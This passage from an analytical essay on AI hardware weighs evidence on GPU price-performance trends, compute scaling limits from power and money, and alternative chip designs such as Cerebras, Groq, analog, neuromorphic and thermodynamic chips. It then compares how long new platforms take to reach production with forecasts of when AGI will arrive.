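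Some of that improvement has already happened. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia doubled its throughput on a standard inference test through software alone. Fu is right that a chip's speed on paper is a poor guide to how much work people will eventually get out of it.

### Price-performance since 2016

Dettmers's claim about 2018 is the easiest part of his argument to test. Epoch AI combined sales and price data for 24 AI chips to calculate how much computing performance the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Adjusted for inflation, performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

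Epoch AI also compares Nvidia's P100, from 2016, with the GB300, an improved Blackwell GPU that went on sale in 2025. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars but has roughly 200 times the performance, so it delivers about 37 times as much per dollar.

Dettmers could object that lower precision accounts for these gains. Epoch AI's measure mostly prevents this, because it multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number:

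score = operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers. Both give a score of 16 × 10¹⁵, so halving the precision to double the speed earns nothing. The GB300 is an exception. It performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits and 15 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits, which is six times as many with a quarter of the bits. Its score is therefore 40 × 10¹⁵ at 16 bits but 60 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits, and the published comparison uses the higher one. The gain from the P100 to the GB300 depends on what one counts:

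| What is counted | Gain in performance | Gain per dollar | Growth per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 133× | 24× | 42% |
| Epoch AI's score | 200× | 37× | 49% |
| Operations at each chip's fastest precision | 800× | 145× | 74% |

Lower precision accounts for a factor of 6 in the 800-fold gain in the last row. At constant precision the gain is still 133-fold, so most of the improvement since 2016 came from other changes.

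But 2016 is a poor starting point for testing a claim about 2018. Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores in 2017, and the P100 already had high-bandwidth memory and fast 16-bit arithmetic. Half of Dettmers's one-off features therefore came before his peak, and the P100 comparison includes the large gain from Tensor Cores. Epoch AI's figures for individual chips separate the periods better. Here the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1:

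| Chip | On sale from | Epoch AI's score per dollar | The same at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| H100, at its 2023 price | 2022 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2.30 | 1.53 |

16-bit performance per dollar rose tenfold in the four years from the P100 to the A100. In the next five years, up to the GB300, it rose only 2.4-fold, or about 19% a year. The GB300 offers slightly less 16-bit performance per dollar than the GB200, though its price also covers more memory.

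The same correction reduces the trend since 2023 by less. If we count only the GB300's 16-bit speed, Epoch AI's data show growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%. Part of that growth comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI prices these at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which excludes the large profit margin included in Nvidia's prices. For the Nvidia chips listed separately in the data, 16-bit performance per dollar grew about 36% a year.

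Dettmers was wrong that price-performance peaked around 2018, though he was right that progress had slowed. The chips of 2024 and 2025 do more than twice as much 16-bit work per dollar as the A100 of 2020. Prices reflect demand as well as technology, and a chip maker with less competition can keep more of each improvement as profit.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025 while their power needs doubled each year, which implies that computation per watt rose 25% a year. In both 2024 and 2025, OpenAI tripled its power capacity and increased its computing power about fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which implies a yearly gain of about a third.

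### Hennessy's view and the newest chips

The computer architect John Hennessy holds a milder version of Dettmers's view. In *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, the slides for a January 2026 talk, Hennessy (2026) wrote that the first decade of chips specialized for AI was near its end and that the "easy gains" were "largely harvested". These gains came from removing general-purpose circuitry that neural networks do not need, and a designer can remove it only once. He also noted that chip manufacturing generations are getting further apart and that on-chip memory no longer shrinks as fast as arithmetic circuits.

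Hennessy reaches a different conclusion than Dettmers. He calls for new algorithms, models, chip architectures and manufacturing technology, designed together, and suggests, with a question mark, that AGI might be five to ten years away.

His own figures for Google's TPUs show how much designers have gained since 2018, with precision held at 16 bits:

| TPU | Operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Chips per pod |
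|---|---|---|---|
| v3 (2018) | 0.12 × 10¹⁵ | 0.9 TB/s | 1,024 |
| v4 | 0.28 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 TB/s | 4,096 |
| v5p | 0.46 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 TB/s | 8,960 |
| v7 (2025) | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7.4 TB/s | 9,216 |

From v3 to v7, a single Google chip became about 19 times as fast, or 52% faster each year, while memory bandwidth grew 35% a year. The last step was the largest, although Google achieved part of it by assembling each v7 from more than one piece of silicon. The slides don't include prices, so they can't be used to refute a claim about performance per cost.

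Nvidia's Rubin, which came out after Epoch AI's price series ends, performs 3.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the GB200. Its memory bandwidth, which Nvidia now lists at a reduced 19.2 TB/s, is 2.4 times the GB200's 8 TB/s. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. He also reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing, so buyers may not get the whole improvement.

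Tests of complete systems suggest much larger gains than any of these specifications. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) cites Nvidia's figures that, on tasks needing fast responses, racks of GB300s have up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of Hopper systems, at as little as 1/35 of the cost per token. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that the GB300 scored about 20 times as high as Hopper on a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis that counts how many AI agents a system can serve.

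A GB300's rated speed at 4 bits is only 7.5 times that of an H100 at 8 bits, and its memory bandwidth is 2.4 times as high. Most of the remaining gain probably comes from linking 72 GPUs in a rack, from software, and from testing at response speeds that Hopper systems can barely reach. Dettmers expected rack-level gains, so these results do not contradict him, but they show that such gains can be far larger than the word "optimization" suggests.

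Over the past year, the total capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their total raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The difference, a factor of nearly 1.8, comes from better memory and better links between chips, which a comparison of operations per dollar would not measure.

Google's newest chips are harder to assess because Google submitted no results for its v7 chip to the inference test on which Nvidia set its records, according to The Decoder. Shipments give a rough idea of Google's progress. Its manufacturing partner Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled, so the average TPU shipped was about 20% more powerful than in the previous quarter.

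### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

Dettmers also assumes that better GPUs used to pay for most of the growth in training compute. They did not. Epoch AI divided the growth of the largest training runs since 2018 into three parts:

| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

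Total growth in that dataset was about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for leading language models since 2020 at fivefold a year. If faster chips account for the same share of that growth, they contribute a factor of about 1.5, and training compute would still grow more than threefold a year even without better chips.

The cost of training the largest models has meanwhile risen 3.5-fold a year, so spending was already growing exponentially during the years in which Dettmers thinks better GPUs kept it roughly linear. Most of the growth in training compute had come from developers spending more money and time, so the end of GPU progress would not be a sudden break. This weakens his argument, but the reliance on money and time also strengthens it, because neither can grow exponentially forever.

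Time will run out first. A developer who wants the best possible model by a given date can start early on today's chips and algorithms, or start later on better ones. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve by a factor g each year. A run that lasts T years and ends on the chosen date then has a value proportional to

T × g^(−T)

The first factor is the time available for computing. The second is the penalty for starting T years early, with older methods and hardware. The product is largest when

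T = 1 / ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so g, the combined yearly improvement, is about 4. The best length for a training run is then 8.6 months. Since training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, Epoch AI expects them to reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If Dettmers were right that chips no longer improve, the best length would rise to about 11 months, because a developer would lose less by starting early.

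Once training runs can't get any longer, growth depends on chips alone. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that the computing power of the hardware behind the largest runs grows about 2.4-fold a year, while the world's total stock of Nvidia computing power grows 2.3-fold. The largest runs can outgrow the total only by taking a bigger share of it. They can do so for a while because the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI chips.

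### Power, memory and money

The supply of new AI chips is still growing quickly, but more slowly than before. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, not the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks in 2025. Advanced packaging joins memory and processor in one unit. Manufacturers can build more factories for memory and packaging, and Nvidia is paying to make this happen. Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. In November 2026 Nvidia also announced agreements with two companies to expand production of substrates, the boards that hold the packaged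 chips.

Suppliers further from AI, such as makers of turbines and electrical transformers, may be more cautious. As Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out, a new factory pays off only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years, and these companies remember earlier booms that ended badly.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with electric power as the tightest limit and chip production next. If Astra took 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest run would have to grow 200-fold to reach that size by the end of 2030, or about 3.4-fold a year. That is slower than the trend of fivefold a year but faster than the 2.4-fold annual growth of training hardware. A developer who added chips no faster than 2.4-fold a year, and did not train for longer, would reach only about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

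At 35% utilization, a nine-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take the equivalent of about 24 million H100s. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, one site would reach 24 million in early 2029. But Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, a pace closer to one doubling every 11 months. At the slower pace, a single site would be ready in mid-2030, slightly too late for a nine-month run to finish that year. The developer would probably have to train across several sites.

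According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle needs about 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. At that efficiency, the equivalent of 24 million H100s would need 38 gigawatts, or about 13 if computation per watt improved by 30% a year for four years. IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out* cites an analysis that assumes the United States will complete 183 of the 509 gigawatts of announced or planned data-center capacity by 2032. A training run that needed 13 gigawatts would take about 7% of those 183 gigawatts, so the national total is less of an obstacle than finding several gigawatts at each of a few sites at the same time.

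Money looks like a tighter constraint. At the price of a GB200, the chips for such a run would cost about $355 billion. If performance per dollar rose 25% a year for four years, roughly the pace from the A100 to the GB200, they would cost about $145 billion. At Epoch AI's rate of 49%, they would cost $72 billion. Buildings, networks and power equipment would add to these costs. The dispute over chip progress matters most here because it changes the price of the 2030 run about fivefold, while the run remains physically possible either way.

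IEEE ComSoc expects the five largest cloud companies to spend about $800 billion on capital investments in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that such spending would exceed the companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders. IEEE ComSoc reports, from Bank of America figures, that the companies had borrowed more than $300 billion so far in 2026, against $136 billion the year before. Some AI companies also rely on deals in which a chip maker helps finance its own customers. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* warns that AI laboratories would suffer first if Nvidia's new leadership became less willing to make such deals.

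Demand has held up so far. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, 110% more than a year earlier. It expects total revenue to rise from $115.8 billion that quarter to $130 billion in the next, even without China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*).

Running models also competes with training for the same chips. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens with a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while rough proxies suggest that demand grows about tenfold. If both trends continue, users will face higher prices or smaller models. Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025 and covers only purchases, so it doesn't capture the rise in the cost of renting B200s during 2026.

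Whether this supports premise 2 depends on how much computation AGI needs. If 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is enough, larger numbers of improved versions of today's chips could plausibly supply it around 2030. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AGI to need 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP. The low end of their range is five times the 2030 figure and would take a few more years to reach. Building more of the same chips would fall far short of the high end.

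### Dettmers's forecast after one year

Dettmers wrote that scaling in 2025 had not been impressive and that 2026 and 2027 needed to go better. He predicted that scaling had one year left, perhaps two. The first year has now passed, and the one-year forecast was wrong. OpenAI completed its largest training run, Nvidia released a faster generation of chips, and AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than a century.

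Some of the evidence is more favorable to him. In mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Astra took 10²⁷ FLOP, the record only doubled in 14 months, far short of fivefold growth a year. Companies keep most of their figures secret, and both numbers are estimates, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks. But a slowdown would be expected if chips and money were becoming harder to find.

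His general rule also fits Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which the best models' scores have risen linearly, by about 14 points a year, while training compute has grown exponentially. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the index has no natural unit and a different scale could turn the same progress into a curve. Compute also doesn't explain the line's slope. Before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, scores rose only 6 points a year, although training compute was growing at least as fast. New methods more than doubled the pace, which is hard to reconcile with his view that ideas in a mature field bring only small refinements.

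The longer version of the forecast runs to December 2027. In nine months at 35% utilization, Colossus 2 could already perform about 12 times the FLOP used to train Astra. Dettmers would be right about the second year only if developers did not use machines of that size for large training runs, or found that such runs no longer produced better models.

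## Machines built differently

If even very large numbers of improved GPUs can't provide enough computation for AGI, some other machine has to provide the rest, as premise 3 assumes. Engineers have proposed dozens of alternatives, but few have reached customers. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists four designs in real deployment: GPUs, chips like Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, Cerebras's wafer-sized processors, and Groq's language processor. All four are digital. Peake mentions chips that compute with analog signals, light or brain-like spikes only as designs in development.

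### Chips that hold the model in fast memory

Cerebras and Groq avoid a GPU's long waits for parameters by keeping the whole model in SRAM, the fast on-chip memory. Cerebras makes an entire silicon wafer into one processor with 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, instead of cutting the wafer into many chips as other manufacturers do. Groq links many small chips, each with about 500 megabytes of SRAM, and its software schedules every operation in advance to the exact clock cycle. Nvidia obtained Groq's design in a $20 billion deal in December 2025 and now builds racks of 256 such chips.

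The specifications below for Groq's rack come from Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, and those for Cerebras' new CS-4 mostly from 凤凰网's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026):

| Rack | Arithmetic (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | FLOP per byte to stay busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 Nvidia Rubins | 1,260 | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s | 910 |
| 256 Groq chips | 315 | 0.13 TB | 40,000 TB/s | 8 |
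| 3 Cerebras wafers | 750 | 0.13 TB | 130,000 TB/s | 6 |

Writing for one user takes 2 FLOP per byte read from memory. At that ratio, a Cerebras rack could in principle use a third of its arithmetic capacity, while a Rubin rack could use 0.2%. But neither alternative has more total arithmetic capacity than the Rubin rack, and each has less than a hundredth of its memory. They answer each user faster, but they don't provide the large increase in total computation claimed in premise 3.

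These machines do have a speed advantage. Artificial Analysis measured Groq's rack at 3,431 tokens per second on a model with 31 billion parameters, while the next-fastest public service managed 870. The comparison favored Groq, because its rack served one request at a time and the public services were shared with other customers. Cerebras reports more than 4,400 tokens per second for each user on a model with 120 billion parameters, up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems. Cerebras says in *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* that its comparisons rest on third-party benchmarks or its own tests.

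Larger models need many wafers. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, works through the example of Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters take up 1.5 terabytes, or 16 gigabytes for each of the model's 93 layers. Twenty-four of the layers need a wafer each, because the wafer also has to store users' conversations. The other 69 fit two to a wafer, for a total of 59 wafers. These would take up 20 CS-4 racks and draw about 2.6 megawatts. Six Rubin GPUs could hold the same parameters, but they would produce each user's tokens far more slowly and serve fewer users.

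Newer manufacturing may not help much. 虎嗅网's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026) reports that SRAM became no denser between the 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer generations, and that memory already takes up half the wafer. It describes Cerebras' market value, which briefly reached $60 billion, as a bet that distillation will soon let small models match today's largest ones. Cerebras also lets customers process prompts on AMD's GPUs, so its wafers partly complement GPUs instead of replacing them.

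### A model built into the silicon

Taalas goes further and builds a model's parameters into the circuits, so the chip never has to fetch them. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) gives Taalas's figures for its first chip, which runs the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The chip produces about 16,960 tokens per second on 200 watts, roughly 48 times as fast as Nvidia's GPUs.

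This works out to 12 millijoules per token. By the GPU energy figures given earlier, reading 8 gigabytes of parameters takes about 190 millijoules and the arithmetic about 16. A GPU serving one user therefore uses far more energy per token than the Taalas chip, but a GPU that shares each reading among a hundred users comes close to the chip's figure. The Taalas chip's more durable advantage is its speed for each user.

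Any change to the model beyond a small add-on requires a new chip, and developers replace leading models every few months. Llama 3.1 8B is about a thousandth the size of the largest models of 2026. AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026, so at least one large chip maker expects some models to stay in use long enough to justify making chips for them.

Etched, another startup, fixes only the architecture in hardware. Its Sohu chip runs only transformers, but it can load any transformer's parameters. In 2024 the company announced that eight Sohu chips would produce over 500,000 tokens per second with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters. This figure is a company projection of the combined output for many users, so it is not comparable with the single-user speeds above.

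### Currents, spikes and light

Analog in-memory chips also avoid moving parameters, but they use physics to do the arithmetic. Each parameter is the conductance of a tiny device where two wires cross. When the chip applies input voltages to the rows, the current in each column is

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

In a crossbar array, each device multiplies the voltage on its row (V) by its own conductance (G), and the shared wire adds the resulting currents, so one step replaces thousands of digital operations.

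The devices are imprecise, however. According to James, their conductances drift over time, vary between devices and settle at only a few stable levels, and the devices wear out. Converting signals between analog and digital at the edges of each grid also takes energy. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, IBM researchers ran a speech recognition network with 45 million parameters on chips of this kind, with accuracy close to that of ordinary software. Larger claims come from simulation, such as a 2025 paper in *Nature Computational Science* that projected up to 10,000 times less energy use than a GPU, but only for the attention step in a model comparable to GPT-2.

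Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips save energy by doing little work where their input changes little. Each artificial neuron keeps its own memory and sends a signal only when its input changes enough. *Mainstream AI workloads too resource-hungry?* (Pereira, 2024) presents Intel's largest neuromorphic computer, Hala Point, as an alternative for heavy AI workloads. Hala Point combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, and draws up to 2,600 watts.

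The best evidence for a language model on Loihi 2 comes from a much smaller test. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a 370-million-parameter model that uses additions in place of matrix multiplication. From a preliminary implementation, they estimated 41.5 tokens per second at 405 millijoules per token. Transformers of similar size on a Jetson Orin Nano, Nvidia's 15-watt GPU for small devices, reached about 15 tokens per second at 720 to 790 millijoules per token.

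The gain is modest, about three times in speed and two in energy, and the GPU ran its models at higher precision. Abreu and colleagues also report that Loihi 2 used at least 14 times less energy than an H100 running the same model. But the H100 produced only 13 tokens per second, although its memory could supply the parameters about 4,500 times a second, so the difference is mostly due to unsuitable software on the H100. By Taalas's figures, an ordinary digital chip uses a thirtieth of Loihi 2's energy per token on a model more than 20 times as large.

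Light-based processors multiply by dimming a beam and add by collecting several beams on one detector. Electronic chips lose much of their energy charging long wires, which light signals do not have to do. In April 2025, engineers at Lightmatter described in *Nature* a processor that ran several neural networks, including BERT, a language model from 2018 with at most 340 million parameters. The processor performed 65.5 × 10¹² operations per second on about 80 watts, or 1.2 picojoules per operation. The demonstration showed that light can do the work accurately, but the processor used no less energy per operation than an H100. The parameters are still stored in electronic memory, and every result has to be converted back into an electrical signal.

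### Computing with thermal noise

Ordinary chips use enough energy to drown out the random motion of electrons. Extropic, a startup, uses that randomness. Its basic circuit, the p-bit, flips between −1 and +1 at random, with odds that depend on its neighbors. The circuit's average value is

average = tanh(b + J₁s₁ + … + J₁₆s₁₆)

Here s is the state of each of its 16 neighbors, J is an adjustable connection strength, b is an adjustable bias, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. A neural network layer can do the same calculation. The chip finds the average by sampling repeatedly, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many samples.

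Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) presents Z1, a chip with about 269,000 p-bits that draws less than a watt. The company sent the design for manufacture in summer 2026 and plans early access in 2027. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026), published in September, estimates the energy needed to run a small language model. Z1 and a digital helper chip would use 0.29 microjoules per token, compared with 40.9 for an H100 running at 10% of its maximum speed. That is a 139-fold gain, or 14-fold if the H100 runs at full speed.

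The estimate leaves out the model's last step, which scores every possible next token. If the helper chip did that too, the total would rise to about 136 microjoules, more than 400 times the published figure. An H100 would also have to do this step, but Extropic does not estimate the energy it would take.

The baseline also favors Z1 because the H100 estimate counts every multiplication, including those by zero. Most are by zero, since a p-bit has few neighbors and each output in Extropic's model therefore depends on only four inputs out of 512 or more. A developer with a GPU would run a smaller model with denser connections, and Extropic's scaling experiments suggest that dense models make better use of each FLOP. Extropic's model has the equivalent of 11.55 million dense parameters, about a millionth the size of the largest models.

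Extropic's figure of 10,000 times less energy comes from an even smaller task. According to Neurohive's *DTM*, the task was generating black-and-white versions of Fashion-MNIST, a set of tiny pictures of clothing. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) attributes the gain to hardware that Extropic had already manufactured, but Extropic presents it as what a chip like Z1 could achieve.

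The helper chip accounts for 97% of the energy in Extropic's main estimate, which illustrates a general difficulty. Suppose a new chip can take over a share f of a computer's energy use and do that part s times as efficiently. The total gain is then

gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a chip takes over work that used 90% of a system's energy, and does that work 10,000 times as efficiently, the whole system becomes only about 10 times as efficient. *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) gives another example from circuit simulations. Its physical system used 5.9 microjoules to generate an image when special hardware also did the final decoding, but millijoules when a GPU did the decoding.

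Some machines of this type exist. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Camsari, 2026) describes one that is built from reconfigurable digital chips and makes more than a trillion random updates a second. It has solved optimization and logic problems but has not run a language model. Normal Computing, another startup, has a working chip for generating images and other media. According to ARIA (2026), the British research agency that funds it, the chip is the first step towards a 1,000-fold gain in energy efficiency, which is a target, not a measured result.

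### Landauer's limit

Physics leaves room for enormous gains. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy for erasing one bit:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A chip that stores a 16-bit result overwrites at least 16 old bits, which takes a minimum of 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. An H100 uses 10⁻¹² joules per 16-bit FLOP, 22 million times as much. Today's multiplier circuits also erase many intermediate bits. Carlsmith's figures imply about 700 erasures for an 8-bit operation, and a 16-bit multiplier has roughly four times as many gates. Counting these erasures, the H100 is about 120,000 times above the limit. Memory is further from the limit, since reading a bit from HBM takes 3 picojoules, a billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one.

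Practical limits come much sooner, partly because a switch that used the minimum energy would be unreliable. The chance that heat flips a switch is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is now the switching energy. A chip with 10¹¹ transistors, each switching a billion times a second, performs about 3 × 10²⁷ switching operations a year. To keep errors below one a year, E has to be at least 63kT, about 90 times Landauer's minimum.

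Wires add much more to the energy use. A wire one millimeter long has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads, and changing its voltage by 0.7 volts dissipates 0.05 picojoules, or 17 million times the minimum. A lower voltage would reduce this loss, but transistors then leak more current when they are off. In "Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu took switching, wires and leakage into account and estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then. At an improvement of 30% a year, they would take about 20 years to reach that level. This room for improvement weakens the case for new physics in the near future.

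Cooling a chip lowers Landauer's limit, but refrigeration takes energy. Amir (2026) reports in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* on a superconducting memory bit that switches at an estimated five times the limit and has a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. The bit works at −269°C, where even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules to remove one joule of heat. This cuts a million-fold advantage to about 14,000-fold, and real refrigerators need several times more energy. The experiment involved only a single bit.

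Reversible logic avoids the limit by not erasing anything. An ordinary AND gate turns two bits into one, so its output does not reveal which inputs produced it. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. The circuit can also recover most of the charge on its wires if it moves the charge slowly. The energy lost per operation is then roughly

loss = (RC/t) × CV²

A reversible circuit, which recovers some of the energy it uses, loses a tenth as much energy per operation when it runs ten times slower, but the owner then needs ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. The electricity to run an H100 costs only about a twentieth of the chip's rent, so this would be a poor trade for most data centers unless they could not get more power at any price. Vaire Computing, a startup, has tested energy recovery in simple circuits, but nobody has run a large AI model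 on reversible hardware.

### The hardware lottery

A new machine also has to compete on work that developers designed for the old one. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) describes how a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks spread after researchers found that GPUs ran them well. Transformers later replaced LSTMs partly because a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which uses more of a GPU's capacity.

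Makers of new chips can therefore run standard transformers, but they then compete with GPUs and software that engineers have tuned for those models for years. Or they can change the model to suit the chip, as Extropic and Abreu's team did, and lose the benefit of some of that work. The adapted model in the Loihi 2 experiment averaged 39.6% on a set of language tests, against 41.1% for a comparable transformer. Qwen2, a slightly larger and more thoroughly trained transformer, averaged 51.1%.

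GPUs and TPUs also keep improving. If their computation per watt rises by 25% to 33% a year, they will be 9 to 17 times as efficient in ten years. A platform that takes ten years to reach the market would have to be 9 to 17 times as efficient as today's chips just to match the GPUs and TPUs sold then.

Defenders of new hardware can also use Hooker's argument. If chips influence which methods succeed, a better method may already exist that nobody has tried at scale because it runs badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing one token after another, may be better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grew with compute makes the existence of such a method more plausible, since a method without suitable chips might never reach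 the scale at which it would outperform others.

This is a good reason to fund other designs, but it isn't evidence that any particular one will lead to AGI. Researchers can look for such evidence before the chips exist. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends developing algorithms for future hardware before it arrives, partly to create a market for that hardware, and Extropic already offers a simulator that runs on GPUs. A method whose loss falls faster with compute than a transformer's would be convincing, even in small simulated tests. Extropic's experiments have not shown this so far. Its sparse models need more operations, so its case depends on each operation using less energy.

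### Years to production and years to AGI

A company can make a first chip quickly but usually needs much longer to reach large-scale use:

| Platform | Work began | First chip or design | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | mid-2024 | about 16 months later | independent tests, 2026 |
| Cerebras | 2016 | 2019 | OpenAI contract worth over $10 billion, 2026 |
| Groq | 2016 | 2020 | Nvidia rack in production, 2026 |
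| Extropic | about 2023 | 2025 | early access to Z1 planned for 2027 |
| Intel's planned architecture | 2026 | none yet | 2036 to 2041 |

Jalapeño is a conventional digital chip for inference. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, call its development extremely fast and report that it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test on several leading open models. OpenAI was its own guaranteed customer and did not need a new kind of software or physics. Cerebras and Groq also used standard manufacturing, yet both took about ten years, partly because fast inference became valuable only when reasoning models and agents did. The last row is a plan by Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Peddie (2026), in *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, reports that Tan wants to spend 10 to 15 years on a new architecture, possibly modeled on the brain.

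Many current forecasts leave far less time. In its November 2026 "Q3.5 Timelines Update", the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. The update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If these forecasts are right, only machines already in production can matter. These are GPUs, TPUs and similar digital chips, with Groq's and Cerebras' for speed. Extropic would barely have delivered its first systems by then.

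The forecasts could easily be too early, and the AI Futures Project has just changed its own substantially. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think transformative AGI is very unlikely before 2043, which would leave time even for Intel's plan. Hardware based on new physics therefore has a realistic chance of contributing to the first AGI only if AGI is at least a decade away or one of these companies moves much faster than Cerebras and Groq did.

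AI could also shorten the wait by designing chips and writing their software, though factories would still take time to build and engineers would still have to test the new devices for reliability. But if making a new platform practical within a few years required AI as capable as the best human researchers, developers would have to build that AI first, on today's kind of chip.
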